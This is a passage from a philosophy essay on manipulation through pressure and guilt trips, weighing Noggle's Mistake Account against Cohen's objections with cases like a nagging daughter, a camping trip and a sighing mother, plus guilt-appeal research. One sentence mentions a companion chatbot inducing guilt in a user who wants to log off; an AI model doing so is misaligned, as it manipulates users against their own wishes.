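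That is a problem for the claim that manipulative pressure works only through akrasia. It's less of a problem for the Mistake Account as a whole, since a belief adopted for the sake of a quiet evening is a faulty mental state, and inducing faulty mental states is one of the two things the account covers. But the account attributes faulty mental states to trickery, and here pressure alone produced one. Its defenders can still say that manipulation induces mistakes, but they can't match each kind of mistake so neatly with its own kind of tactic.

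Finally, the father may judge soundly that giving in is worth the peace it brings, as he would if the harm from the later quarrels were 60 and the harm from the lesson were small. He may resent having to choose, but he has weighed the harms correctly and acted on the result, so his agency has not failed. Cohen argues that people who give in for good reasons may still have been manipulated. If so, manipulation would not require the target to make a mistake.

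Even the father may find it hard to tell which of these has happened. Someone who has just given in has a motive to decide that it was worth it. Regret is not a reliable guide either, because people also regret sensible bargains they wish they had never had to make.

The akrasia account also assumes that acting against one's own judgement is a mistake, which some philosophers would question. Sebo (2014), in *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia*, suggests that people have somewhat different beliefs, desires and preferences in different situations, so someone can rationally do what he thinks is best for "part of me" while acting against what he thinks is best for "me". Sebo argues that many of us do this in everyday life, and that it meets all the criteria for akrasia without necessarily being irrational or blameworthy. The father who gives in at the end of a working day might be an example,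 because part of him wants an hour with a book and giving in is a way to get it.

The father's original judgement may also have been wrong. Nomy Arpaly uses the case of Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in Jim, an escaped slave, but can't bring himself to do it, and so does the right thing against his own judgement. If the father was wrong about the phone, his daughter has likewise nagged him into a good decision. But he deserves less credit than Huck, who is responding to Jim as a person, which is a good reason even if Huck doesn't recognise it as one. The father bought the phone because he wanted to read. Even if buying it was the right decision, it seems fair to say that he made it in the wrong way and was lucky in the result.

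### Wearing down

People who give in to nagging often say that the other person wore them down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Cholbi argued in 2014 that a manipulator may wear down someone's resistance to temptation until she forms intentions that don't reflect her considered values. Cholbi explains this by ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource that runs low with use. Each refusal would then use up some of the self-control the father needs for the next one. This would explain why the twentieth request succeeds where the second failed, even though it contains no new argument. It would also explain how the akrasia that the Mistake Account requires arises.

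The theory became popular after an experiment that Roy Baumeister and colleagues published in 1998. They sat hungry students in front of fresh chocolate biscuits and radishes and told some of them to eat only the radishes. These students then gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about eight minutes, while those who had eaten the chocolate kept trying for about nineteen. In 2010 Martin Hagger and colleagues pooled 198 tests of the theory and found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations. With an effect that size, if you randomly pick one person who has just exercised self-control and one who hasn't, the first will do worse on the next task about 67% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

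Larger studies with plans fixed in advance have found much smaller effects. In 2016 Hagger and colleagues reported results from 23 laboratories and 2,141 participants. Some participants had to press a key whenever a word contained the letter "e", but hold back if another vowel was close to it. All participants then did a task that required ignoring distracting information. The average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. Defenders of the theory objected that the letter task was a poor way to deplete self-control.

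Kathleen Vohs and colleagues tried again in 2021, with 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants. Each laboratory used one of two procedures. The effect was 0.06, which the team could not distinguish from zero, and the data were about four times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one of roughly the size they had expected. When they put back the participants their rules had excluded, the effect rose to 0.08 and became statistically significant. In another study that year, Junhua Dang and colleagues had 12 laboratories give 1,775 people a different pair of tasks and found a significant effect of 0.10.

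So there may be a small effect, at least for some tasks. But even an effect of 0.10 raises the figure of 50 in 100 only to about 53, which would hardly explain why a father who has refused nineteen times gives in on the twentieth. The replications used short computer tasks, so they don't show that people stay as firm under long, unpleasant pressure, such as a week of a daughter's nagging. They do, however, remove most of the experimental support for the idea that each refusal drains a store of willpower, so Cholbi's explanation of nagging now rests on weak evidence.

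The akrasia account doesn't depend on that explanation, because repeated requests can succeed even if the father's self-control never weakens. Suppose he has a 95% chance of holding out on any given evening, and that this chance never falls. The probability that he holds out for twenty evenings in a row is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%, so he will probably buy the phone at some point. His daughter has to succeed only once, since he is unlikely to take the phone back the next morning.

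He also learns from the repetition how persistent she is, though nothing new about phones. On Monday he might guess that she will lose interest within a few days, and rate the burden of later quarrels at 20. By Friday she has shown no sign of stopping, and he raises his estimate to 50. Leaving aside what she learns from winning, refusing stops being worthwhile once that estimate passes 40. He has drawn a reasonable conclusion from a week of evidence, though to others his will appears to have collapsed, and he might describe it that way himself. Because he relies on this evidence, a shrewd daughter will try to look more stubborn than she is, and if he believes the act, her nagging has become a kind of trickery. If she really is that stubborn, he has made no mistake. But he has a reason to give in only because she refuses to stop, which she could do whenever she liked.

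## A trip announced in front of the children: when giving in is the right choice

Nora wants to take the family camping and her husband, Paul, doesn't. While they are discussing it, Nora calls out to the children to ask who wants to go, and they cheer. Paul still dislikes the idea, but he now judges, correctly, that going would be better than disappointing them, so they go.

The example comes from Anne Barnhill's 2014 essay "What Is Manipulation?", which doesn't name the characters. Cohen uses the example against the akrasia account of pressure, which implies that Nora manipulated Paul only if he acted against his own judgement. Nora pressured Paul by making it awkward to refuse. She didn't trick him, since he understood exactly what was going on, and nobody would call it coercion. Cohen thinks that Paul's decision was rational, even wise, and that Nora manipulated him all the same. If so,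 pressure can be manipulative without leading anyone into a mistake, and the Mistake Account is wrong about pressure.

This case is harder for the account than that of the teenager who wants a phone. Whether her father was right to give in depended on quarrels that never took place. But Paul hardly needs to predict anything, because the children are already cheering.

Suppose that staying at home is worth 0 to Paul and the trip is worth −10, even counting his pleasure in the children's fun. Once Nora has raised the children's hopes, staying at home would also disappoint them, so it is now worth −15. Going is better by 5, so Paul chooses well. But he ends up at −10, and he would have been at 0 if Nora had kept quiet.

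How much of the children's disappointment Nora caused depends on whether they already wanted to go camping. If they had been asking for months, Paul should already have been taking that into account, and her question only reminded him. If they had never thought of it, she created nearly all of their disappointment by raising the subject, much as Irving created the unpleasantness of his sulk, although here it falls mainly on the children.

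Defenders of the Mistake Account could deny that Nora manipulated Paul. The children will be going on the trip too, so asking them what they want seems fair. And if the parents had agreed at breakfast to let the children decide, nobody would object to the same question. But Nora asked in the middle of a disagreement, left out the drawbacks, and was counting on a cheer that Paul would find hard to go against. Most people would probably call that manipulative, and Paul surely would. Still, a reaction to such a short example is not strong evidence against a theory, and Cohen himself expects people to disagree about particular cases.

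Such disagreement is more likely over another of Cohen's examples. A beggar watches a family until they go into an expensive chocolate shop, and only then asks the father for money. The father often gives to charity but would have walked past a minute earlier. Now his hand is in his pocket, his children are watching, and the chocolates make the beggar's need look more urgent. He gives, and by his own values he is right to. Cohen counts this as manipulation even though the father makes no mistake. But the beggar only chose his moment, and most of the father's reasons for giving were there all along. If choosing a good moment were enough, every charity that appeals for money in December would be manipulating its donors. Nora did more, because she created the disappointment that Paul had to weigh.

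### Changing the options or changing the mind

Another reply is that Nora changed Paul's situation and left his mind alone, so a theory about mistakes doesn't have to cover her. Noggle's early theory, in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), set aside cases where the manipulator alters the victim's circumstances rather than the victim.

Many writers have drawn a similar line. The sociologists Donald Warwick and Herbert Kelman distinguished "environmental" from "psychic" manipulation in 1973. The political scientist William Riker called the environmental kind "heresthetic" and described it as "structuring the world so you can win". Politicians do this when they redraw electoral districts or add an amendment to a bill so that its supporters will vote against it. Barnhill separates manipulation that changes someone's options or situation from manipulation that directly changes their attitudes. Her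 definition of manipulation covers only direct influence that makes someone fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion, so it seems to leave out her own camping trip. Claudia Mills would rather not call changes to the external features of a choice "manipulation".

In Rudinow's story, Smith deceived the police but only cornered the psychiatric clinic, whose staff knew what he was doing. Nora seems to have cornered Paul in the same way.

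Emotional blackmail is much harder to classify. Irving's threat to sulk changes Tonya's objective situation, because she can no longer carry out her plan and keep his goodwill. By Mills's criteria, that puts it in the same category as redrawing electoral districts. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the threat tampers with Tonya's psychology at least as directly as Iago's trick with the handkerchief tampers with Othello's. Iago only leaves an object where it will make Othello suspicious, but his trick counts as psychological because it gives Othello a false belief. Classifying Irving's threat as psychological would be just as awkward, since Tonya may have no false beliefs about it and no inappropriate emotions. The entry concludes that we still need a good account of the difference and of whether it matters morally.

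This makes it hard to use the distinction to save the Mistake Account. If the account can leave out Nora because she only changed Paul's situation, it should leave out Irving too, but emotional blackmail is one of the things it is meant to explain. It might help that Irving can stop sulking whenever he likes, while Nora can't make the children forget what she asked. Tonya therefore has a reason to hold out that Paul lacks, since Irving may stop once he sees that sulking doesn't work. But this doesn't show that she makes a mistake if she gives in, because she may know that Irving can keep sulking for a very long time.

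Cohen rejects the restriction for other reasons. He thinks it conflicts with how people use the word, and that direct and indirect influence blend into each other. The restriction also leaves out most of what people now discuss as manipulation, such as a cafeteria putting salads at eye level so that customers will choose them. Noggle later included some such influences, arguing that they draw attention to something irrelevant to the choice. Cohen answers that someone with a short lunch break who takes the salad in front of him isn't choosing badly.

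Defenders of the account could also reply that manipulation always induces a mistake in somebody, though not always in the person whose conduct the manipulator wants to change. Smith had to fool the police before he could corner the clinic, and perhaps Nora had to mislead the children, who cheered because they thought their parents were offering a trip when they were still arguing about it. Children in many families may be misled this way. But suppose Nora and Paul's children are older, know that their parents disagree, and cheer because they want to go. Nobody has made a mistake, but Paul would still disappoint the children by refusing, and Nora seems no less manipulative.

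Paul's mistake might instead be overlooking what Nora will learn from his giving in, since she may bring in the children whenever she is losing an argument. If he overlooked that, he chose badly, like the father who forgot about future nagging. But the example stipulates that Paul judges correctly, so we have to assume that he considered this and still had most reason to go.

### A hurried friend and a good habit

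In another of Cohen's cases, a friend is wavering between two options, one of which is clearly better by his own standards. He always gets to the better option in the end, but he has trouble making final decisions, and this option may not be available for long. Someone who cares about him rushes and prods him, knowing it will make him anxious and irritated, until he shouts that he will take the better option, and he does. Cohen says this pressure bypassed the friend's reason and was manipulative, although the friend made no mistake and didn't act against his better judgment.

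"Bypassed" seems too strong, because the friend had done his thinking and the prodding cut short only his hesitation. But if he thought he ought to sleep on it, he acted against his own judgement about when to decide, even though he chose the right option. And if he named that option only because it came to mind first and he wanted the prodding to stop, he was right only by luck. Renzo would count leading someone to do the right thing for the wrong reason as manipulation.

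We can remove these complications by supposing that the friend knew he was dithering and chose the better option on its merits. In that case he made no mistake, but it is also much less clear that anyone manipulated him. The prodding was unpleasant, but it worked much as a deadline would have. The camping trip is the better counterexample, because Nora still looks manipulative even when we remove Paul's mistakes.

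Cohen's most general objection concerns people who give in when they have slightly more reason to refuse. He argues that social life is full of pressures, and that a well-adjusted person is ready to yield to some of them. Such people have some doubt about their own judgement, know that other people may see things they can't explain at the moment, and have a sense of when to trust them. Cohen stresses that they yield out of a cultivated habit, not by calculating how much energy to spend on resisting. If the habit is good, giving in may not be a mistake even when it leads to a somewhat worse result.

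That is plausible when several friends urge someone to leave a party and can't say why in front of the host, but less so when the influencer plainly just wants his own way. Irving's sulk gives Tonya no hint that he has noticed something about her plan that she has missed. Besides, a good habit can lead to a mistake on a particular occasion. It is sensible to trust road signs, but a driver who follows a sign that someone has turned round still goes the wrong way. A defender of the Mistake Account could say the same about a person whose healthy readiness to yield is exploited by a manipulator. But there is nothing wrong with the driver's thinking. His only mistake is where he ends up, and it would be odd to call that akrasia.

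Cohen also doubts that overreaction explains which inducements are manipulative. He imagines two inducements that are equally strong and that the recipient perceives as equally strong. An offer of money might seem like an ordinary bargain while an offer of sex seems manipulative, and between some sexual partners the reverse might be true. Noggle's defenders could reply that these reactions depend on what is proper to offer in a given relationship. That is probably part of the explanation, but it is an odd reply for them to give, because it suggests that we often call pressure manipulative without thinking about mistakes.

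### Whether manipulation is bad in itself

Cohen's own theory can account for Paul's case because it doesn't define manipulation by any single feature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that seeing an influence as manipulation means seeing it as operating a person like a mechanism. Several features make this comparison more or less apt, including getting into the target's head, exploiting a psychological vulnerability, acting in a way that isn't transparent, having effects the target doesn't want, and departing from what people expect in the situation. Nora was open, but she knew that Paul can't bear to disappoint the children, and he didn't expect to settle the matter by asking them. So her conduct resembles clear cases of manipulation in some ways and not in others. This description seems accurate, but it leaves open whether she did anything wrong.

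The *Journal of Practical Ethics* has scheduled an issue on that question for September 2026, in which Noggle and Cohen each present a view and comment on the other's. Four other writers are to comment in March 2027. Noggle thinks that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. Cohen questions whether mistakes are bad in a way that explains why manipulation is bad. In his encyclopedia entry, Noggle himself adds that people often experience manipulation as a violation, and a mistake, such as misreading a timetable, needn't feel like one.

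Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, goes further and denies that manipulation is inherently wrong, even to a degree that other considerations could outweigh. He argues that no feature that would make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. This isn't quite enough, because every case might still have at least one of these features, just as every crime breaks a law but not always the same one. Cohen needs a case of manipulation with none of them. The hurried friend might be one, if that is manipulation, but Nora's case is doubtful because she arguably exploited Paul's love for his children.

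Cohen also argues that manipulation isn't inherently bad, because it is a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate, get over psychological barriers and understand one another where reasoning would fail or backfire. Well-timed flattery, for example, can get a shy guest talking. But something can be indispensable and still be bad in itself. Dentists can't do without drilling, yet we would prefer a treatment that involved less of it. Still, Cohen's examples make it hard to condemn someone just by showing that they acted manipulatively, so Paul will have to say what was wrong with Nora's conduct in particular.

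### What Paul can complain about

Going by the numbers, Paul could complain that Nora made him worse off. But even if the weather were perfect and he enjoyed the trip more than anyone, he might be glad they went and still think she shouldn't have done it that way. He can't complain that she damaged his judgement, because it worked perfectly well.

The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation, when it is wrong, violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved. This fits Paul's complaint well. He and Nora were deciding something together, and she made it very difficult for him to go on disagreeing. If a grandmother who knew nothing of the argument had asked the children the same question, Paul would have been in the same awkward position, but she wouldn't have wronged him. Gibert's view that wrongful manipulation always infringes some independent right could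 give a similar answer. According to the encyclopedia, though, the right must be one we already have reason to believe in. Partners plausibly owe each other a joint decision about family holidays whatever we think about manipulation, although a right to equal say over camping trips in particular sounds invented.

In an abstract for the Society for Applied Philosophy's *Annual Conference 2026* (2026), Sean Aas proposes a separate right to mental integrity. He argues that some high-pressure sales tactics are wrong because they overwhelm our mental defences, even if they involve no independent deception, coercion or harm. This might explain a complaint by the hurried friend, who sweats as he shouts out his choice, but it doesn't explain one by Paul, whose defences held up well enough for him to judge correctly.

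In another abstract for the Society for Applied Philosophy conference, Saba Bazargan-Forward and Yuan Yuan describe a wrong closer to his, which they call moral exploitation. It occurs when one person's culpable moral failure gives someone else a new obligation. A person who doesn't do her fair share of a duty leaves more of it for others. A failure can also create a new kind of duty, as when members of marginalised groups have to educate privileged people about injustice. In both cases the wrong works through the victim's agency because it relies on the victim's conscience. Someone who didn't care about morality could ignore the new obligation.

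Nora likewise relied on Paul's being a decent father. A more selfish man would have let the children sulk. But the theory doesn't quite fit her. Bazargan-Forward and Yuan distinguish moral exploitation, which comes from a passive failure, from moral coercion, which uses active threats. Nora actively created a situation in which the children would suffer if Paul refused, a little like the army that puts civilians in front of its soldiers, though with much less at stake. She did more than neglect a duty and leave him to deal with the result, but she made no threat. It is also doubtful that Paul had an obligation to go, since parents may disappoint their children about holidays. He had a strong moral reason to go, whereas the paper's abstract concerns obligations.

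Bazargan-Forward and Yuan conclude in their abstract that moral exploitation doesn't usually justify a victim in refusing the new obligation, though it can make refusing less wrong and less blameworthy as the burden grows. That still seems right for Paul. If he refused to go in order to teach Nora a lesson, the children would suffer for it. He can go camping and still tell her, once the children are asleep, that she shouldn't have asked them in the middle of an argument. It would be reasonable for her to apologise and let him choose the next holiday.

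## Guilt trips: guilt as a reason and guilt as a cost

Nora got her way because Paul didn't want to disappoint the children. In a guilt trip, the person who stands to be disappointed is usually the influencer. Suppose Sam, who is thirty, has arranged to go walking with friends over a long weekend. When he tells his mother, Ellen, who lives by herself, she sighs and says, "Go and enjoy yourself, I'll manage alone." Sam feels guilty. He thinks it over for an evening and then cancels.

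Ellen never asked Sam to stay, and if he accuses her of trying to make him feel guilty, she can reply that she told him to go. But Sam knows that sigh and has no doubt that she would prefer him to stay. He also had a whole evening to think, though it is less clear whether he treated his guilt as evidence that going would wrong his mother or as a cost, a bad feeling that he could end by staying.

### Two versions of Sam's evening

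If Sam treats his guilt as evidence, he asks what it is about. He remembers that Ellen had an operation in March, that he promised to visit more often afterwards, and that he has been once. He decides that it would be shabby to leave her alone this weekend, and he cancels. Weighing his guilt means checking it against the facts about his mother. He then stays home because of his promise, and he would have the same reason to stay if he felt no guilt.

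If he treats his guilt as a cost, he may cancel even though he believes Ellen will be perfectly all right. She has friends on her street, and he had lunch with her on Sunday. But he expects to feel guilty all weekend, and walking in that mood hardly seems worth the train fare. He would be weighing the trip against a feeling, as he might weigh it against a forecast of rain, without needing to consider what he owes his mother.

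Ellen says the same words in both versions, and Sam does the same thing. The difference shows only when something else changes.

| What changes | If guilt was evidence | If guilt was a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ellen's sister decides to spend the weekend with her | Sam goes, because Ellen will have company | Sam stays if he expects to feel guilty anyway |
| A pill would remove Sam's guilt and change nothing else | Sam stays, because he would still be letting her down | Sam takes the pill and goes |

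Most people in Sam's position would probably do some of both, and might not know which mattered more. Guilt feels bad largely because it makes the action seem wrong, so someone who wants to stop feeling guilty has a motive to conclude that he ought to stay.

Treating guilt as a cost can be rational. If the guilt would spoil the weekend, Sam is prudent to cancel. If he thinks the walk is worth the guilt but cancels anyway, he is acting against his own judgement, like the father who bought the phone. When Sam treats guilt as a cost, his complaint against Ellen is that she made the weekend worse for him. Whether she did depends on whether the guilt is fitting. If Sam has broken a promise, he would have felt bad as soon as he remembered it, and Ellen only reminded him. If he owes her nothing this weekend, she has created a cost, as Irving does by sulking, although Sam's own conscience produces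 the guilt once she has prompted it.

### How good the evidence is

People can feel guilty without having done anything wrong, and even without thinking that they have. Zhao, in *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing*, describes Darin Strauss, who at eighteen killed a classmate when her bicycle swerved across two lanes in front of his car. The police found that he was not at fault, and he didn't blame himself, but he felt guilty for decades. Emotion Researcher's *The Functions of Guilt* gives a milder example, in which someone feels guilty for turning down an old friend's romantic advances, though it may be nobody's fault. The same essay argues that guilt can encourage people to learn from their mistakes and make amends. Guilt is therefore useful but often misleading evidence of wrongdoing.

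A guilt trip can make guilt worse evidence of wrongdoing than usual. In an invented example, Sam initially thinks there is a 20% chance that going away would wrong his mother. When no one prompts him, he feels guilty 90% of the time when he is about to wrong someone and 30% of the time when he isn't. If he feels guilty unprompted about going away, he should raise his estimate to (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 43%.

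Now suppose that Ellen sighs whenever he goes away, and that her sigh makes him feel guilty 95% of the time, whether or not he is about to wrong her. He then learns nothing from feeling guilty, so his estimate should stay at 20%. If he treats the guilt as though it had come unprompted, he will raise his estimate to 43% and may cancel for no good reason.

This seems to be the best case for saying that a guilt trip subverts reason. Sam is deliberating, and he is right to take his guilt seriously in general, but Ellen has produced the feeling in a way that makes it useless as evidence. Still, he can correct for this if he notices it. He can also ask her whether she would like him to stay. If she says yes, he can treat that as a request, and he may find out whether she is lonely or simply likes having him around. If Ellen sighs only when she is really struggling, he would be foolish to ignore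 her sighs.

### Whether it matters that the guilt is deserved

On the view that manipulation is trickery, a guilt trip tricks the target into feeling inappropriate or excessive guilt. Noggle (1996) argued that beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals, and that acting manipulatively means trying to make someone's mental states fall short of them. On his account, an emotion should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters most in it, so trying to induce inappropriate or excessive guilt would count as manipulation.

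Noggle illustrates the point about attention with a couple, Hansel and Gretel, who have agreed to take turns choosing where to eat. It is Gretel's turn, and she wants Lebanese food. Hansel wants Chinese food, so he sulks. Gretel already knows what he would like, and he may not be trying to change what she believes. He wants her sympathy to make his preference count for more than it should on her turn. Similarly, Sam always knew that Ellen would be alone, but her sigh could make him think of little else.

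On this account, moving someone's emotions towards their ideals isn't manipulation, as with the public warnings about smoking. Noggle calls it "non-rational counselling" and gives the example of someone who describes starving children in Rwanda so vividly that a listener becomes sad enough to give the children's suffering its proper importance. By the same reasoning, if Sam has neglected his mother and hasn't thought about it, Ellen can make him feel as guilty as he should without manipulating him.

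Cohen quotes Noggle applying this to guilt over clearly immoral acts, and agrees that it is usually true. But he argues that someone can "rub in" a real fault manipulatively. Societies have norms about who may rebuke whom, over what, in what language, and how far it is anyone's business to make sure the criticism sinks in. More generally, Cohen objects that Noggle judges an influence by the state of mind it produces, when the process can be manipulative even if that state of mind is ideal.

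Noggle has a good answer to many cases of rubbing it in. A person who brings up a forgotten birthday for the fifth time is usually trying to produce more guilt than it warrants, and guilt that is too strong isn't fitting. Cohen needs a case in which the target feels exactly as guilty as he should. Suppose Sam promised months ago to fix Ellen's boiler this weekend and then forgot. Ellen remembers on Monday but says nothing until Friday evening, when Sam's friends are waiting outside in the car. Sam's guilt is fitting, no stronger than it should be, and relevant to what he does next. Yet Ellen seems to have manipulated him by waiting, because he could have found a plumber if she had reminded him on Monday.

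So Cohen appears to be right that fitting guilt doesn't rule out manipulation. But Ellen's conduct is manipulative in this case because she waited until Sam had no other way to keep his promise, which has more to do with his options than with his guilt. Noggle could also say that she was unkind in some other way, since he accepts that someone who offers sincere counsel can still be pushy or cruel.

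### Whose standard counts

This argument works only if we know how guilty Sam ought to feel. Noggle doubted that there is an objective standard for what people should feel, because reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or annoyance, shame or regret. He considered using the target's own standard but settled on the influencer's. On this view, Ellen acts manipulatively if she tries to make Sam feel guiltier than she thinks he should.

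He gives two main reasons. One is that lying works the same way, since a person who says what she believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true. The other is that people could otherwise act manipulatively without knowing it, and it makes little sense to forbid what people can't tell they are doing.

By this standard, Ellen is not manipulating Sam if she sincerely believes that grown children should spend every long weekend with their mothers, just as Noggle's 2020 wording would have cleared the nagging daughter. Noggle accepts this, saying that some people who sulk for attention really believe they are entitled to it and are selfish rather than manipulative. But Sam might reasonably object to how his mother treats him as well as to her opinions.

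According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other writers, including Jason Hanna, hold that the emotion or reason must be objectively faulty, while Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent on the question. An objective standard supports Sam's complaint, but it also has an awkward result. Suppose Sam has neglected Ellen, but she thinks he has been an excellent son and makes him feel guilty purely to get her way. By this standard she hasn't manipulated him, because his guilt is fitting, even though she was trying to mislead him.

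Each standard seems reasonable for a different purpose. Noggle was mainly interested in what it is to act manipulatively, and Ellen's beliefs matter for that. But when Sam is deciding whether to trust his guilt, he needs to know what he really owes her. Her sincerity doesn't help him much, because parents can be sincerely wrong about what their children owe them.

Noggle also admits that the influencer's standard is hard for other people to apply. Sam would have to know how guilty Ellen thinks he should feel, how guilty she thinks he already feels, and what effect she expects her sigh to have. Noggle concludes that we would do better to encourage people to feel guilty about their own manipulative acts than to set up a system of blame or punishment.

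### Joan's presents

Ellen may not have to be trying to make Sam feel guilty. In a 2014 example discussed in the encyclopedia, the philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her less attention than she thinks they should. In Manne's telling, it is plausible both that the presents are a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty and that Joan does not consciously intend this. Manne later suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to.

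Noggle's early account has trouble classing Joan as manipulative. She doesn't consciously intend to lead anyone astray, and she might think her relatives should feel guilty, since she thinks they owe her more attention. Someone who agrees with Noggle could deny that she is manipulative, or say that she has the intention but doesn't recognise it. Signs of an unrecognised intention might be that the most expensive presents go to whoever has rung least often, or that Joan asks about the presents when nobody has rung.

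Marcia Baron proposes a weaker requirement, that manipulators aim to get someone to do what they want and are reckless about how they do it. She adds that they need not be aware of this aim. This fits Ellen well if she wants company and doesn't much care whether Sam stays out of affection or just to stop feeling bad. Klenk goes further in *Interpersonal Manipulation* and argues that manipulators are negligent about whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person, so people can manipulate unintentionally. That would cover Joan, but it might also cover too many other people. A widow who sighs because she is sad probably hasn't considered whether her sigh reveals a reason to her son. If she isn't trying to influence him, it seems harsh to call her manipulative.

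Joan's relatives can judge whether the guilt her presents cause is fitting without knowing what she intended. An expensive watch from Joan might remind her nephew that he hasn't rung her since Christmas, and that is a real fault. But the price of the watch has nothing to do with how serious the fault is, so if he feels guiltier than he would have over a pair of socks, the extra guilt is probably not fitting. The same goes for guilt that a companion chatbot produces in a user who wants to log off, whether or not anyone designed it to.

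### What guilty people do in experiments

*Guilt and Social Influence* (O'Keefe, 2000) describes guilt as naturally suited to exploitation because it moves people to act and because people who matter to us can arouse it. Psychologists had been studying guilt's effect on behavior since the 1960s, usually by leading participants to believe they had done harm and then giving them a chance to help. *Ameliorative helping and the transgression-compliance phenomenon* (Chilenski, 1978) reviews many of the early experiments. In a study by Freedman, Wallington and Bless (1967), participants either lied to the experimenter about what they knew of a test or knocked over a set of index cards, and the researchers then asked them to volunteer for more experiments. Carlsmith and Gross (1969) had participants give a learner electric shocks, then asked them to make telephone calls for a campaign to save redwood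 trees. In a field study by Regan, Williams and Sparling (1972), people who thought they had broken a stranger's camera had a chance to help someone else pick up spilled shopping.

People who had done harm generally helped more than people who hadn't. Peng, Huang and colleagues report in a later review that O'Keefe found an average correlation of 0.28 between doing harm and complying with a request. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effect of Guilt on Compliance* (Boster and colleagues, 2016) combined 47 results and found a correlation of 0.26, or 0.35 after correcting for measurement error and a restricted range of outcomes. If half the participants had done harm and half of all participants agreed to help, a correlation of 0.26 would mean that about 63% of those who had done harm agreed, compared with 37% of the others.

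It is less certain that guilt was the cause. Chilenski found that few of the experiments had measured guilt, and that participants might not have felt much. Someone who gives shocks because a scientist told him to, or whose machine breaks through no fault of his own, has an obvious excuse. Chilenski therefore ran an experiment varying how responsible participants were for some harm and whether the help he asked for would undo it. They helped more when their help would undo the harm. They felt more responsible when he meant them to, but neither feeling responsible nor feeling guilty affected how much they helped.

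This suggests that people wanted to repair the harm, as Sam does when he keeps his promise to visit. But the field study suggests another motive, because picking up a stranger's shopping does nothing for the owner of a broken camera. People who help a stranger may be trying to feel better, or to think better of themselves. *Effects of positive and negative requests on compliance following transgression* (1974) gives some support to the second possibility. In that experiment, people who had done harm complied most when the request was socially desirable, but they were no more willing than anyone else to comply with a negative request. So guilt, if that is what they felt, didn't make them more willing to do whatever they were asked. The paper concludes that people comply more after doing harm if complying raises their self-esteem.

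None of this cleanly separates wanting to repair a wrong from wanting relief, since repairing a wrong is also a good way to stop feeling guilty. A better test would be to cheer guilty people up in some unrelated way before asking them for help. Those who wanted only to end the feeling should then help less, just as Sam would go walking if he had the pill, while the change in mood should make little difference to those who wanted to repair the harm.

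### Blunt appeals

Ellen's remark is closer to a charity advertisement than to a broken camera, because she tries to make Sam feel guilty about something he hasn't done yet. Researchers call such messages guilt appeals, and their effects are smaller. *When guilt works* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) combined 26 studies, with 7,512 participants in total, that compared a guilt appeal with a neutral message. The average effect on feelings, attitudes, intentions and behaviour together was 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.28). With an effect that size, someone who had seen a guilt appeal would score higher than someone who hadn't about 55% of the time.

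*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Guilt on Health-Related Attitudes and Intentions* (Xu and Guo, 2018) found a much stronger correlation, 0.49, across eight studies with 2,061 participants. But it covered only health, and Peng and colleagues point out that several of its studies manipulated things that weren't intended to arouse guilt. The lower figure is probably the better guide to guilt appeals in general.

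The common claim that blunt guilt appeals arouse more guilt but persuade people less is better supported on guilt than on persuasion. Peng and colleagues report that when O'Keefe compared more and less explicit appeals, the more explicit ones were less persuasive (a correlation of −0.26), but the comparison covered only five studies. *Guilt Appeals in Persuasive Communication* (Turner and Rains, 2021) drew on 26 results and found that more intense appeals aroused more guilt (a correlation of 0.29) and more anger (0.24, from eight results). The amount of guilt an appeal aroused had no relationship, linear or curved, to its effect on attitudes and intentions. So making people feel guiltier doesn't seem to reliably persuade them, but the evidence that it backfires is thin.

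This doesn't rule out the idea that people give in to end a bad feeling. A worse feeling should give them a stronger reason to end it, but there are easier ways to stop feeling guilty than doing what an advertisement asks. A reader can turn the page, or decide that the charity has no right to lecture her. Anger may make this easier, because it is hard to feel guilty towards someone who seems to be bullying you.

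Peng and colleagues also found that appeals had smaller effects when they blamed the audience for someone's suffering or presented the cause as under the audience's control. If guilt worked only as evidence of wrongdoing, blame should make an appeal stronger, at least when people believed it. Appeals had larger effects when the victim was personally close to the audience, or not human, and when they recommended a way to make amends. Most of these differences became uncertain when the researchers analyzed all the factors together. The effect of control remained, but the effect of blame was only marginal.

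Scientific American's *Guilt-Tripping for the Public Good Often Achieves Its Intended Result* describes an experiment that used a gentler way of producing guilt. Researchers gave 257 students one of four messages from an invented marine charity and asked half of the groups to imagine being an animal that had swallowed a plastic bag, which increased their empathy. Students with more empathy felt more guilt, and those who felt more guilt were more inclined to use fewer bags. These last two findings are only correlations, but they fit the idea that guilt can move people by drawing their attention to someone else's suffering.

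"Go and enjoy yourself, I'll manage alone" shares several features with the more effective appeals. Ellen is close to Sam, she doesn't blame him, and he can easily see how to make it up to her. If she had said "You're abandoning me", he might have become angry and gone. Most of these studies used messages from strangers, so we can't tell from them how often a remark like hers succeeds. But Sam can't ignore his mother the way he could ignore a stranger's message, and if he mainly wants to stop feeling guilty, the easiest way is probably to cancel.

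## A doctor's displeasure: pressure, threats and coercion compared

A doctor recommends a drug, but his patient isn't convinced she should take it. He makes clear that he will be upset if she refuses. She finds this intimidating and wants to stay on good terms with him, so she agrees. The case comes from a 1986 book on informed consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. They class it as manipulation, which they place between persuasion and coercion. Refusing would be "awkward and difficult" for the patient, but not overwhelmingly difficult.

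The patient doesn't seem to reason badly, since she will need this doctor again and he may take more trouble over a patient he likes. If he has wronged her, the explanation is probably not a flaw in her reasoning.

### A scale of pressure

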